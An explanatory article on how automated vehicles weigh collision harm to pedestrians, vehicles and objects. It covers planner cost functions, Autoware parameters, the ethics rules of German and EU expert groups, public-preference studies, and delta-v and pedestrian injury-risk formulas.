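# How automated vehicles and robots weigh harm to pedestrians, vehicles and debris

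## How a detected object comes to influence a driving decision

An automated vehicle's sensors measure what lies around it, and its software works out what each object probably is, estimates where it will go next, and chooses a path and a speed. Because the measurements contain errors and people change direction, almost every path carries a small chance of a collision. The software therefore needs a way to compare a small chance of hitting a person with a larger chance of hitting a car, a pole or a piece of debris. Engineers sometimes write that comparison down as numbers. In other systems, it results from training data or from settings that someone chose for another reason. Robots that share pavements and warehouses with people need to make the same comparison at lower speeds.

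### From sensor to path

When a person is standing at the kerb 50 metres ahead of an automated car, the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, returns a small cluster of points. The cameras supply shape and colour, and radar supplies speed. Perception, the software stage that interprets these readings, groups them into one object, draws a box around it and gives it an object class, which is a label such as pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle, static object or unknown. It may also give each possible label a class probability, such as 85% for pedestrian, 10% for cyclist and 5% for unknown (illustrative figures). Tracking links this detection to earlier ones to calculate the object's speed and heading.

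Prediction software then uses the label, the track and usually a map to estimate where the person may go. It produces a separate path for each possibility, such as staying put or stepping into the road. The planning software, or planner, generates possible paths and speeds for the car, compares options such as carrying on, slowing down or moving over within the lane, and picks one. A controller turns the chosen path and speed into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats with new measurements.

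The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Vehicle Automation Report* documents this complete process for an Uber test car that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car carried one lidar, eight radars and ten cameras. Its perception system tracked each object, calculated its heading and velocity, and gave it one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The software used the label to assign the object a goal, which for a vehicle in a travel lane was usually to keep moving along that lane. From the goal and the object's past positions, it generated several possible trajectories for the object, and it changed the car's motion plan if one of them crossed the car's path. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were already directly in the car's path.

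Some of the obstacles a planner receives have no label. *Planning component design*, a document for Autoware, an open-source driving system that companies and universities build on, lists both labelled objects and a cloud of points showing only obstacle positions among the planner's inputs. The planner's main output is a trajectory, usually ten seconds long in steps of a tenth of a second. Automatic emergency braking is a last layer after the planner, and it uses the point cloud because it has to work even when perception has failed.

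### Expected harm and harm weights

Many planners choose among paths with a cost function, a formula that gives each possible path a score, and pick the path with the lowest score. Delay, uncomfortable braking and broken traffic rules can all add to the score. For collisions, the formula needs the probability that a collision happens and its severity, meaning how badly a person would be injured. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm.

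Many papers call this product risk. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define it as the expected severity of an event such as a collision. Their full version is an integral: it runs over every relative position, heading and speed at which the two road users would touch, and multiplies the severity of each case by how probable that case is. For a first look, one multiplication per path will do. Let severity be the chance that somebody suffers a serious injury, and compare two paths (the figures are illustrative):

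Path A, close to a pedestrian: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005
Path B, close to a traffic cone: 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.0001

Path B wins by a factor of 50, even though contact is ten times as likely.

The harm weight of an object class is how much a collision with it counts against a path, compared with other classes. In this example, a collision with the pedestrian counts 500 times as much as one with the cone, entirely because of the difference in severity. An engineer could also triple the weight for all vulnerable road users, meaning people in traffic without a vehicle body around them. That factor of three would reflect a judgement about whom the vehicle ought to protect, not a finding about injuries. Anyone reviewing the system should want to know which part of a harm weight came from crash data and which part from such a judgement.

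A planner that gives every object the same weight is easy to build because, as Tolksdorf and colleagues observe, constant severity leaves only the probability of collision to compute. Applied to the two paths above, this rule reverses the decision. The car passes close to the pedestrian, with a 1% chance of collision, to avoid a 10% chance of hitting the cone. It would keep doing so until the chance of hitting the cone fell below 1%. When severity is included, even a certain collision with the cone scores 0.001, a fifth of the figure for path A. A planner that only considers the probability of collision therefore still uses harm weights, but it gives a traffic cone the same weight as a pedestrian.

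A system can also treat all objects equally by being cautious and assuming that each one might be a person. An emergency brake that works from unlabelled points comes close to this. The drawback is false alarms, such as braking hard for a carrier bag, which surprises the driver behind. So even when every object gets the same weight, somebody still has to decide what that weight should be.

### Five places where classes can get unequal treatment

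The software can treat classes of object differently before the planner applies its cost function, the obvious place to look for harm weights. Differences can arise from the list of labels, the detection threshold and the motion that the software predicts for each label. The planner's costs and limits can then add further differences, as can the training objective in systems that learn to drive.

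Later stages of the system can take special care with a class of object only if that class has its own label. Uber's system had four labels, so it had to classify a wheelchair user or a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, a bicyclist, a vehicle or "other". Engineers may leave a class out simply because the training data held too few examples of it, without intending to affect how the vehicle treats that class.

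A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and the software discards candidates that score below a detection threshold. An older version of Autoware's documentation for one lidar detector gives a default threshold of 0.4. If a detector tends to give small children lower scores than cars, using the same threshold for every class discards more of the children and raises their miss rate (the share of people present that the detector fails to detect). A lower threshold for pedestrians alone would catch more of them but cause more false alarms. Choosing the threshold therefore implicitly weighs the harm of missing a pedestrian against the harm of a false alarm, though the setting would be in a perception file that a reviewer of the planner might never open.

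Predicted motion matters because expected harm depends on the probability of a collision multiplied by a harm weight. If the software predicts that an object beside the lane will stay there, that probability is close to zero, so the expected harm is small even with a very large harm weight. These predictions commonly depend on the object's label. *map_based_prediction*, an Autoware module, requires the label as part of its information about each object, according to its description. Another prediction module publishes forecasts only for objects whose label is on a configured list, according to Autoware. The *Prediction Module* from WATonomous, a university team, first retrieves the object type from perception and then applies motion models for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system did not always produce a full forecast even when the label was correct. It assigned pedestrians away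 from a crosswalk no explicit goal, only a possible trajectory based on their observed velocity.

Weights are easiest to read in the planner, although they often aren't expressed as multipliers. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* lists the sideways clearances the planner keeps when steering around a stopped object. The module always keeps the hard margin and adds as much of the soft margin as there is room for. The safety check in the last column tests whether nearby objects would make the detour itself dangerous.

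| Object class | Hard margin (m) | Soft margin (m) | Included in safety check by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.2 (0.7 if parked) | 0.3 | Yes |
| Bicycle | 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Motorcycle | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Unknown | −0.2 | 0.7 | No |

A pedestrian gets more room than a car waiting at a light, but a parked car gets a larger hard margin than a pedestrian. Autoware uses the larger margin because a door may open or somebody may climb out. The extra half metre protects a person the sensors cannot see, so the table doesn't rank the classes by how much each is worth.

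The module measures margins from a padded box around the object, with 0.5 metres of padding for a pedestrian and 0.1 for an unknown object. With padding and hard margin added together, a pedestrian keeps at least 1.0 metre of clearance. The hard margin for unknown objects is negative, so a path may overlap the object's outline by about 10 centimetres. The documentation doesn't explain the negative margin. A plausible reason is that many unidentified clusters are leaves, exhaust or sensor noise, and a car that swerved around all of them would make little progress. Other modules also use object labels. According to Autoware's documentation, the stopping module has a list of object types to stop for and a separate lateral limit for unknown objects, and the crosswalk module has separate on/off switches for pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles and unknown objects.

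The training objective is the quantity that a learning system is trained to improve. Engineers may train a network to match what human drivers did, or train it in simulation with penalties for bad outcomes. If the penalty for a collision is the same whatever the car hits, the network has the same weights as the collision-counter in the example above. If the objective is imitation, nobody specifies a weight, and the network learns whatever clearances and speeds the recorded drivers used around people.

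Somebody deliberately chose the half-metre clearance for pedestrians and can be asked to defend it. But when the detector scores a child at 0.38 or labels a wheelchair user "other", the unequal treatment is a side effect of choices about data, computing time or false alarms, and there may be no record that anyone considered it. Reviewers who read only the cost function will miss it.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

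How easily a reviewer can find the weights depends on the system's design. In a modular design, engineers develop perception, prediction and planning as separate programs with defined interfaces. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes this design as easier to interpret and engineer, but notes that errors propagate, so a wrong label in perception leads to a wrong forecast and then a wrong plan. In an end-to-end design, a single training process adjusts everything between the sensor data and the driving output.

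The term "end-to-end" causes some confusion because it describes how engineers train a network but doesn't specify its internal structure. Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo makes this point in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A network can have separate parts for perception and planning and still be trained as a whole, a design usually called modular end-to-end. A monolithic network has no such divisions.

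All of these designs are in use or under development in late 2026. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Waymo uses a mixture. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), training signals pass through the entire model, but the model still produces explicit objects with attributes, and a separate onboard validation layer checks each trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer a "hard backstop" against paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* keeps a hand-written, rule-based planner as the default, with a learned one as an option at launch. The design also includes a selector that would check and rank candidate paths from several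 planners, but version 2.0.0 does not yet run it.

Waymo told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at the scale on which it operates. Waymo has the longest driverless record, but it also stands to gain if regulators adopt its standard, as Axios pointed out. The two camps' systems may differ less than either camp suggests. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly undivided network. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because developers of driverless systems may use components that they never publish, a limitation that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) acknowledges in its survey of the field.

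In a rule-based modular system, a reviewer can open a parameter file and find 0.5 metres next to "pedestrian", but a monolithic network has no such entry. How it weighs harm depends on the choice of driving data and on any rewards or penalties applied during training. For Tesla, this is part of the appeal. Understanding AI reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI work, said at a conference that Tesla had found "codifying human values was really difficult" in its older modular software. In a post on X quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy described self-driving cars as "constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit, and argued that training on human data gives the cars values aligned with human ones. Human data certainly contains human habits. Autoware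 presents a learned planner's ability to absorb the driving style of London or Mumbai as an advantage, but the planner could also absorb how closely drivers in each city pass people on foot.

A mixed design like Waymo's sets the weights in several places. Waymo trains the Driver, its driving software, in simulation using rewards and penalties, and a second model, the Critic, evaluates the Driver's behaviour. Waymo lists safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and comfortable braking among the Critic's criteria. The validation layer adds fixed limits. Waymo does not say in its two posts how the penalty for striking a pedestrian compares with the penalty for striking a parked car, or whether the limits differ by object class. An outside reviewer would have to infer this from the car's behaviour, for example by simulating the same street with a cone at the kerb and then with a child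 there, and comparing the car's speed and clearance.

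## Deciding which differences between road users may count

Suppose a simulation shows an automated car leaving more room for a child than for a cone, and more room for a cyclist than for another car. Few people would object to favouring the child over the cone, but the cyclist is a harder case because there is a person inside the other car too. Whoever sets the weights has to decide which differences between people may count, and justify that decision.

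### Equal worth, unequal injury

People often confuse the claim that some people's lives matter more than others' with the claim that the same impact injures some people more than others. A harm weight can be based entirely on the claim about injury.

A pedestrian hit at a given speed might have a 30% chance of serious injury, while a belted driver in a collision at the same speed might have a 1% chance (illustrative figures). An engineer who counts every serious injury as 1, whoever suffers it, gets weights of 0.30 and 0.01. The collision with the pedestrian counts 30 times as much, even though the engineer treats an injury to either person as equally bad. A reviewer can check this by dividing each weight by the chance of injury, which gives 1 in both cases. If the pedestrian's weight were 0.60, the result would be 2, a sign that the engineer had added a judgement to the injury data.

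De Moura, Chatila and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, measure harm by multiplying the change in a person's velocity during the collision by a coefficient for physical vulnerability. They derive the coefficient from published curves of fatality risk, and the formula has no term for who the person is.

Giving everyone equal worth doesn't settle what the car should do. When every available action leads to a collision, the software by de Moura and colleagues can apply any of three rules, which can select different actions. Suppose one action gives a pedestrian an expected harm of 0.40 and an oncoming driver none, while another gives each of them 0.25 (illustrative figures again). The utilitarian rule minimises total harm, so it selects the first action, with a total of 0.40 rather than 0.50. The rule based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls starts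 from the most equal split and departs from it only if that lowers the largest individual harm without making anyone else worse off. This rule selects the second action, as does the egalitarian rule, which penalises unequal harm.

### Two expert panels and German law

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car executives and a Catholic bishop, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The ministry (BMVI) published the commission's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The government adopted an action plan to implement them that August, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. In 2020 a group of 14 experts advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*.

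German law adopted some of this. In 2021 parliament added a clause on accident avoidance to the Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909). A 2022 ordinance supplies the technical detail (available from the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz).

| Possible ground for unequal weights | German commission (2017) | EU expert group (2020) | German law on accident avoidance |
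|---|---|---|---|
| Person against animal or property | Accept damage to animals or property if that prevents injury to people | Other benefits cannot make up for more physical harm to people | Human life has the highest priority |
| Physical vulnerability | Pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users | Cars may behave differently around groups that suffer disproportionate harm | No specific rule |
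| Inside or outside the vehicle | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice those who do not | No category of road user may be worse off than with conventional driving | Where lives are at stake, outsiders must not rank below occupants |
| Number of people | No offsetting of victims, but reducing the number of injuries in general may be justifiable | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Personal characteristics | Strictly prohibited in unavoidable accidents | Endorses earlier bans on using age or sex, but allows extra caution around some groups | Prohibited where lives are at stake either way |

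The German commission wrote its rules on victims for accidents that the car can no longer avoid. The EU group focused more on how ordinary driving distributes risk, and treated the unavoidable accident as a limiting case. It considered a car's behaviour in such an accident acceptable by default if the car had followed the group's principles throughout the events leading up to it and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the situation. The EU group's approach is closer to how a planner works, because the planner's cost function applies the same weights on a quiet street as in the last second before a crash.

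### People, animals and property

Almost nobody disputes that people come before property, but the German commission recognized that following this rule could sometimes cause greater harm. A car that avoids a pedestrian by hitting a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and one that hits a power installation might black out a city. According to BMVI's report, the commission adopted the rule anyway because engineers could implement it and it would reduce harm in most cases. The statute is a little narrower. It puts human life first but otherwise only requires the system to consider the importance of the interests at stake, so it doesn't expressly put preventing a minor injury ahead of preventing major property damage.

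The rule that preventing injury comes before protecting property is harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If that priority were absolute, a car would have to scrape a parked van to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of bruising a pedestrian. Nearly every path carries some risk of injury, so property damage would matter only when choosing between paths with equal risk. Giving injury a very large but finite weight avoids this, but then enough property damage can outweigh a tiny risk to a person.

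The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) leaves property damage out of its harm estimate. Such a planner can still count hitting a concrete pole as harmful, because the collision may injure the people in the car.

The German commission reasoned that animals can suffer, so protecting highly developed animals should take priority over preventing ordinary property damage once injury to people can be ruled out. That condition usually decides what the car should do on a real road, where swerving around a deer may put it in front of a lorry.

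### Physical vulnerability

Vulnerability is the strongest justification for unequal weights, since equal concern for everyone's injuries means taking more care around people who are more easily hurt. The EU group went further and proposed using automated cars to correct existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists account for 3% of the hours and 9% of the deaths (illustrative figures), their ratio is 3. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce that ratio. Cars might slow down near cyclists or give them more space, even if that leaves less space for others.

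The group insisted that this would not give cyclists' safety greater value, because the aim is to correct an inequality that partly results from how people drive now. It would allow the adjustment only if the car can reliably detect the category of road user, there is evidence that the category's ratio is high, and the total harm to any other category does not rise above its current level.

Cyclists have a high ratio partly because they are easily injured, and a weight based on severity already includes that. An engineer who multiplies the weight by 3 to match the ratio counts the same fragility twice. A multiplier is still defensible as a matter of fairness, if the engineer labels it that way.

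The philosopher Patrick Lin's example of two motorcyclists raises a more difficult objection. If only one wears a helmet, a car that minimises injury would hit that rider rather than the other, penalising the one who took precautions. The same logic steers cars towards vehicles with better crash protection. Setting weights by broad class removes the helmet problem because all motorcyclists get the same weight, but it makes injury estimates somewhat less accurate. Cars would also still shift risk from cyclists to people in sturdier cars. That seems tolerable to the extent that those people face less expected harm to begin with, and the EU group's cap on harm to other categories limits how much risk can be shifted.

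### The number of people

A planner that adds up expected harm person by person automatically takes into account how many people are at risk. Three pedestrians who each face a 10% chance of serious injury add 0.3 expected serious injuries to the total, compared with 0.1 for one pedestrian. The German commission was divided over whether this is acceptable.

The commission argued for sparing the larger group on the grounds that nobody knows in advance who will be in which position. Imagine six people, five of whom will end up in a group and one alone, with each equally likely to be the one alone. Each has a one-in-six chance of being a victim if the car always spares the group, and a five-in-six chance if it always spares the person alone, so all six would choose the car that spares the group. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand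 even though it harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

The argument depends on everyone's risk decreasing equally, a condition that the commission set. But someone who usually walks alone gains less from such a car than someone who usually walks with a school group.

The commission also refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It relied on a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court rejected the shooting down of hijacked airliners because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere instruments. But the members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many will survive. Parliament left the matter out of the statute, and the ordinance doesn't address it either, so manufacturers have to decide.

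The choice also depends on what a car can detect. A car can often count the pedestrians on a crossing but not the passengers behind another car's tinted windows, so a planner that counts people would systematically undercount those in vehicles. The software by de Moura and colleagues avoids this by ignoring the number of people, so it treats a full car the same as one carrying only its driver.

### Age, sex and other personal characteristics

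One argument for protecting the young is that they have more years to lose. That is a claim about worth, the kind the German ban most obviously targets. But the same impact is also more likely to seriously injure an 80-year-old than a 30-year-old, so a planner that strictly followed the injury data would give older pedestrians a higher weight.

The German rule also prohibits weighing harm by vulnerability when the estimate relies on age, sex or "physical or mental constitution", because it bans distinctions based on these traits whatever their purpose. Separating worth from vulnerability therefore shows which weights are compatible with equal respect, but not which ones are permitted. One practical argument for such a broad ban is that a car that estimates people's ages will get some of them wrong, and outsiders would struggle to verify that it used the estimates only to predict injury.

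The EU group, by contrast, suggested extra caution around young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight, who may be harder to predict or less able to get out of the way. The two positions are compatible if the ban applies only once an accident is unavoidable and the caution applies before that. But *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* itself acknowledges that it may be hard to pinpoint when a car passes from managing risk to facing a dilemma. One workable approach is to use these characteristics to set speed and clearance, but not to estimate how bad a collision would be.

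Geisslinger and colleagues leave age, sex and quality of life out of their harm estimate, which distinguishes only between protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and unprotected ones. They also give less weight to people who break traffic rules, but that distinction is based on conduct and needs a separate defence.

### Public preferences

The best-known evidence on what the public wants comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018). Visitors to a website decided whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, knowing who would die in each case. Each session had 13 dilemmas. The dilemmas varied in nine factors, including the potential victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The experiment collected about 40 million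 decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Respondents most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one, though the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan and Saudi Arabia. Respondents also favoured people of higher status and had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

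Using these results as weights would break German law on age and favor executives over homeless people. Critics conclude from this that popular preferences should not set weights at all, since a majority can want something unjust. The sample is also a problem because participants were self-selected, and most were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties.

The study's format also made people choose one side over the other. In a 2020 response to the study, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both sides equally, and most people chose it when the sides differed in characteristics such as age, sex and status. This suggests that the original results overstated how much the public wants to rank people.

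Awad and colleagues argued that policymakers need to know where a rule will meet resistance, because ethical principles will achieve little if the public rejects cars that follow them. Their aim was more modest than critics sometimes assume. The risk of rejection is a good reason to run surveys and to explain an unpopular rule carefully, but not to replace the rule with the survey result.

Dilemmas in which someone is certain to die are also a poor model of the decisions planners make. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues tested choices under risk in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), two experiments with 1,638 participants. The car could stay in its lane or swerve, and either action might lead to a collision. Participants knew the probability of a collision in some cases but not in others. Their judgements shifted with the stated probabilities, but many considered staying in the lane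 and braking a reasonable default even when it did not minimise the expected loss. A planner that simply minimises expected harm may therefore swerve when the public would rather it braked.

In Ethical Valence Theory, which Evans, de Moura, Chatila and colleagues published in 2020, each road user has a moral claim on the car's behaviour. The claim's "valence" is how strong society considers it to be, and the harm a collision would do is estimated separately. A chosen moral profile then determines how the car resolves conflicts between claims, including how far it puts other people's claims ahead of its occupants'.

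The theory's proponents offer it as a way to test how acceptable different moral positions are, not to decide which one is right. Keeping valence separate from harm makes the social judgement easy for a reviewer to find. But people can put any ranking into the theory, and in Germany a valence based on age would be illegal where lives are at stake.

### Occupants and outsiders

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran online surveys in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016). Most participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more pedestrians, and wanted other people to buy them, but for themselves they preferred a car that protected its passengers. They were about a third as likely to consider buying a car if the government required it to make such sacrifices. Geisslinger and colleagues worry that these preferences give manufacturers a reason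 to program cars to protect their passengers at the expense of weaker road users.

One argument for favouring occupants is that it could also protect pedestrians. If driverless cars are safer for everyone, putting buyers off them leads to more pedestrian deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a human-driven car causes 100 units of harm to people outside it, a neutral driverless car causes 50, and a driverless car that favours its occupants causes 55. If 20% of cars are driverless and neutral and the rest are human-driven, the average is 90. If favouring occupants raises the driverless share to 60%, the average falls to 73, so people outside the cars are better off. Another argument is that occupants have entrusted their lives to the vehicle and cannot jump clear of it. The German commission also held that nobody may require a car's user to give up their own life for others.

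People outside the vehicle can answer that they did not choose the danger and may get nothing from the trip. The occupants brought a heavy, fast object into the street, and they have belts, airbags and a steel body to protect them. On this view, the buyers want to pass their own risk on to other people, and their willingness to pay for this doesn't make it legitimate. The adoption argument would also justify almost any degree of bias as long as total harm kept falling.

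That argument also depends on how strongly buyers react, and an answer in an online survey is weak evidence of what people will buy. For *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), Krügel and Uhl asked participants in a representative German survey to position a driverless car in everyday traffic. Participants accepted some risk to themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the conflict is milder when the stakes are small risks instead of certain death.

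The dispute affects fewer situations than its prominence suggests. Even if pedestrians and occupants are given equal worth, the injury chances used earlier make a pedestrian collision count 30 times as much as one that threatens only a belted driver. Braking in the lane usually protects both. Favouring one side matters when avoiding a pedestrian would put the occupants in grave danger, for example by sending the car off a bridge.

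A Mercedes-Benz manager appeared to say in 2016 that the company's driverless cars would put their occupants first, although the company later rejected that reading. The German ordinance now prohibits putting occupants first when the only way to save their lives is to endanger the lives of people outside the vehicle. The EU's type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, published in the *Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union* (2022), contains a similar rule.

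These provisions are stricter than the EU group's requirement that no category be worse off than with conventional driving. The biased car in the example would meet that requirement, because it causes 55 units of harm to outsiders instead of 100, but it would break the ordinance if it put its occupants' lives ahead of outsiders' lives. Equal weights would comply with the ordinance. Weights that favour outsiders would also comply, unless they put occupants at greater risk than in a conventional car, which the EU group's requirement would forbid too.

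## Estimating how badly each kind of collision would hurt someone

To weigh harm by injury, a planner must predict the chance of injury for every candidate path. It cannot detect how many people are in another car, where they are sitting or whether they are wearing seat belts, but it can estimate the two parties' masses and speeds and the angle at which they would collide. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues uses these estimates to calculate the chance of serious injury in two steps.

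### Change in velocity

The planner starts with delta-v (Δv), the change in a road user's velocity during the collision. Crash researchers have used it since the 1970s, and *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) cites evidence that two rival measures predict injury no better. It also has a practical advantage, which *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) points out: software can estimate it in advance from the conservation of momentum. For road user A colliding with road user B:

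Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the closing speed, the speed at which the two parties approach each other. It is the sum of their speeds in a head-on collision and the difference in a rear-end collision. The fraction splits the closing speed between the parties according to their masses, with the lighter one getting most of it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) derives the same fraction by assuming, as a simplification, that the two parties stay together after the impact.

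Take a 1,900 kg car that hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, or 36 km/h:

Pedestrian: 1,900 / 1,975 × 10 = 9.6 m/s
Car: 75 / 1,975 × 10 = 0.4 m/s

The pedestrian reaches almost the car's full speed in an instant, while the car hardly slows. The pedestrian's walking speed makes little difference, since crossing at 1.5 m/s would raise the closing speed only from 10 to 10.1 m/s.

### From delta-v to serious injury

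Doctors and crash investigators grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where 1 is minor and 3 is serious. A person's MAIS is the grade of their worst injury, so MAIS3+ means at least one serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues use the probability of MAIS3+ as their measure of harm, H, and calculate it with a logistic curve:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1 Δv − c_area))

The curve is S-shaped and lies between 0 and 1. The coefficient c0 sets how low it starts, c1 sets how fast it climbs, and c_area shifts it according to which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The researchers fitted the coefficients to police-reported US crashes from the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample. They fitted separate curves for protected and unprotected road users, the latter including both pedestrians and cyclists.

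The raw data made a hit on the driver's side look worse than the same hit on the passenger's side, only because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's seat often isn't. The researchers made the two sides symmetrical so that the planner would not treat passengers as less fragile.

The coefficients are hard to trace. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger's 2024 doctoral dissertation, plots the curves without listing the numbers. The page for the planner's public code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, credits a bachelor's thesis on harm prediction by Tobias Geissenberger. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reuses the formula to train a driving agent and gives a full set of coefficients, with c0 as 4.457 and c1 as 0.177 for Δv in metres per second. The area term is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431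 for a rear impact. It lists no area term for a frontal impact, which presumably means zero.

With these values, each extra metre per second of delta-v raises the odds of serious injury by 19%. At a delta-v of 50 km/h, the chance of serious injury is 12% for a frontal impact, 15% for a side impact and 8% for a rear impact. The table applies both formulas to four collisions at 10 m/s, treating the pole as infinitely heavy and every impact as frontal for the moving car.

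| What the 1,900 kg car hits | Δv of the thing hit (m/s) | Δv of the car (m/s) | Chance of serious injury to someone in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing pedestrian, 75 kg | 9.6 | 0.4 | 1.2% |
| Stationary car, 1,500 kg | 5.6 | 4.4 | 2.5% |
| Loose crate, 10 kg | 9.9 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Fixed pole | 0 | 10.0 | 6.4% |

An occupant of the stationary car would have a 2.0% chance of serious injury in a rear impact and a 3.8% chance in a side impact. To get the chance that anyone is seriously hurt when each car has one occupant, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* adds the two occupants' probabilities and subtracts their product, which avoids double-counting cases where both are hurt. For a rear impact, the result is 4.4%.

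The crate's 1.2% chance of serious injury is too high for a change in speed of five centimetres per second. A logistic curve never reaches zero, and this one still gives 1.1% when delta-v is zero. This matters when one object is very light, because a car can hit a crate at any speed with a delta-v close to zero. Geisslinger recognized the inaccuracy but did not expect it to matter, because two objects with no delta-v are both standing still, which is true of two cars. A simple repair is to subtract the value at zero, which reduces the crate's figure to about 0.01%. Another option is a curve that starts at zero, such as the one for fatal injury in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, which divides delta-v in miles per hour by 71 and raises the result to the fourth power.

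A second problem is that Li and Okhrin apply a single set of coefficients to all road users. For the pedestrian in the example, these coefficients give a 6% chance of serious injury. In Geisslinger's plots, only the curves for protected users vary with the area of impact, so the published coefficients probably describe people in vehicles. If so, a planner that used them for pedestrians would underestimate the risk of serious injury, because it would treat pedestrians as if they were protected by a vehicle body and a seat belt.

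### Pedestrian injury by speed, age and vehicle height

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, has produced better figures for pedestrians. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2025) analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Of these, 149 happened in Michigan between 2015 and 2022, and the rest in California, New Jersey and Texas in 2022. Investigators estimated the impact speeds from physical evidence, crash simulations and the vehicles' data recorders.

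Their formula for serious or fatal injury is also a logistic curve, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with

z = −0.460 + 0.091 S + 0.039 H − 0.119 M + 0.029 A + 0.002 S H

Each input is a difference from the sample average. S is impact speed minus 42.79 km/h, H is the height of the bonnet's front edge minus 85.25 cm, and A is age minus 42.42 years. M is 1 for a man or 0 for a woman, minus 0.59, though sex made no meaningful difference.

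For an adult of average age hit at 36 km/h by a car of median height (75 cm), the formula gives a 21% chance of serious injury, more than three times the figure from Li and Okhrin's coefficients. Halving the speed to 18 km/h reduces the formula's figure to about 7%. Across the whole sample, the chance of serious injury reached 10% at 24 km/h and 50% at 49 km/h, and the chance of death reached 50% at 68 km/h.

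The chance rises with age, from 15% for a 30-year-old to 44% for an 80-year-old in the same 36 km/h collision. These are central estimates from a small sample. Across the published confidence interval, fifty extra years could multiply the odds by anything from about 1.6 to 18. A planner in Germany could not use the age term where lives are at stake, so its designers would have to fix age at a population average, which would understate the harm to older pedestrians and overstate it for younger ones.

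Delta-v doesn't account for vehicle height. Replacing the 1,900 kg car with a 3,000 kg pickup raises the pedestrian's delta-v by only 1.4%, from 9.62 to 9.76 m/s, because the car already weighs 25 times as much as the pedestrian. But with a front edge 109 cm high, the median for pickups, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 38% chance of serious injury at 36 km/h, compared with 21% for the car. At 56 km/h, the chances are 91% for the pickup and 52% for the car. A tall front hits the torso directly and tends to throw the person forward into the vehicle's path, where it may run them over. An operator knows how tall its own vehicles are, so it has little reason to leave height out of its estimates.

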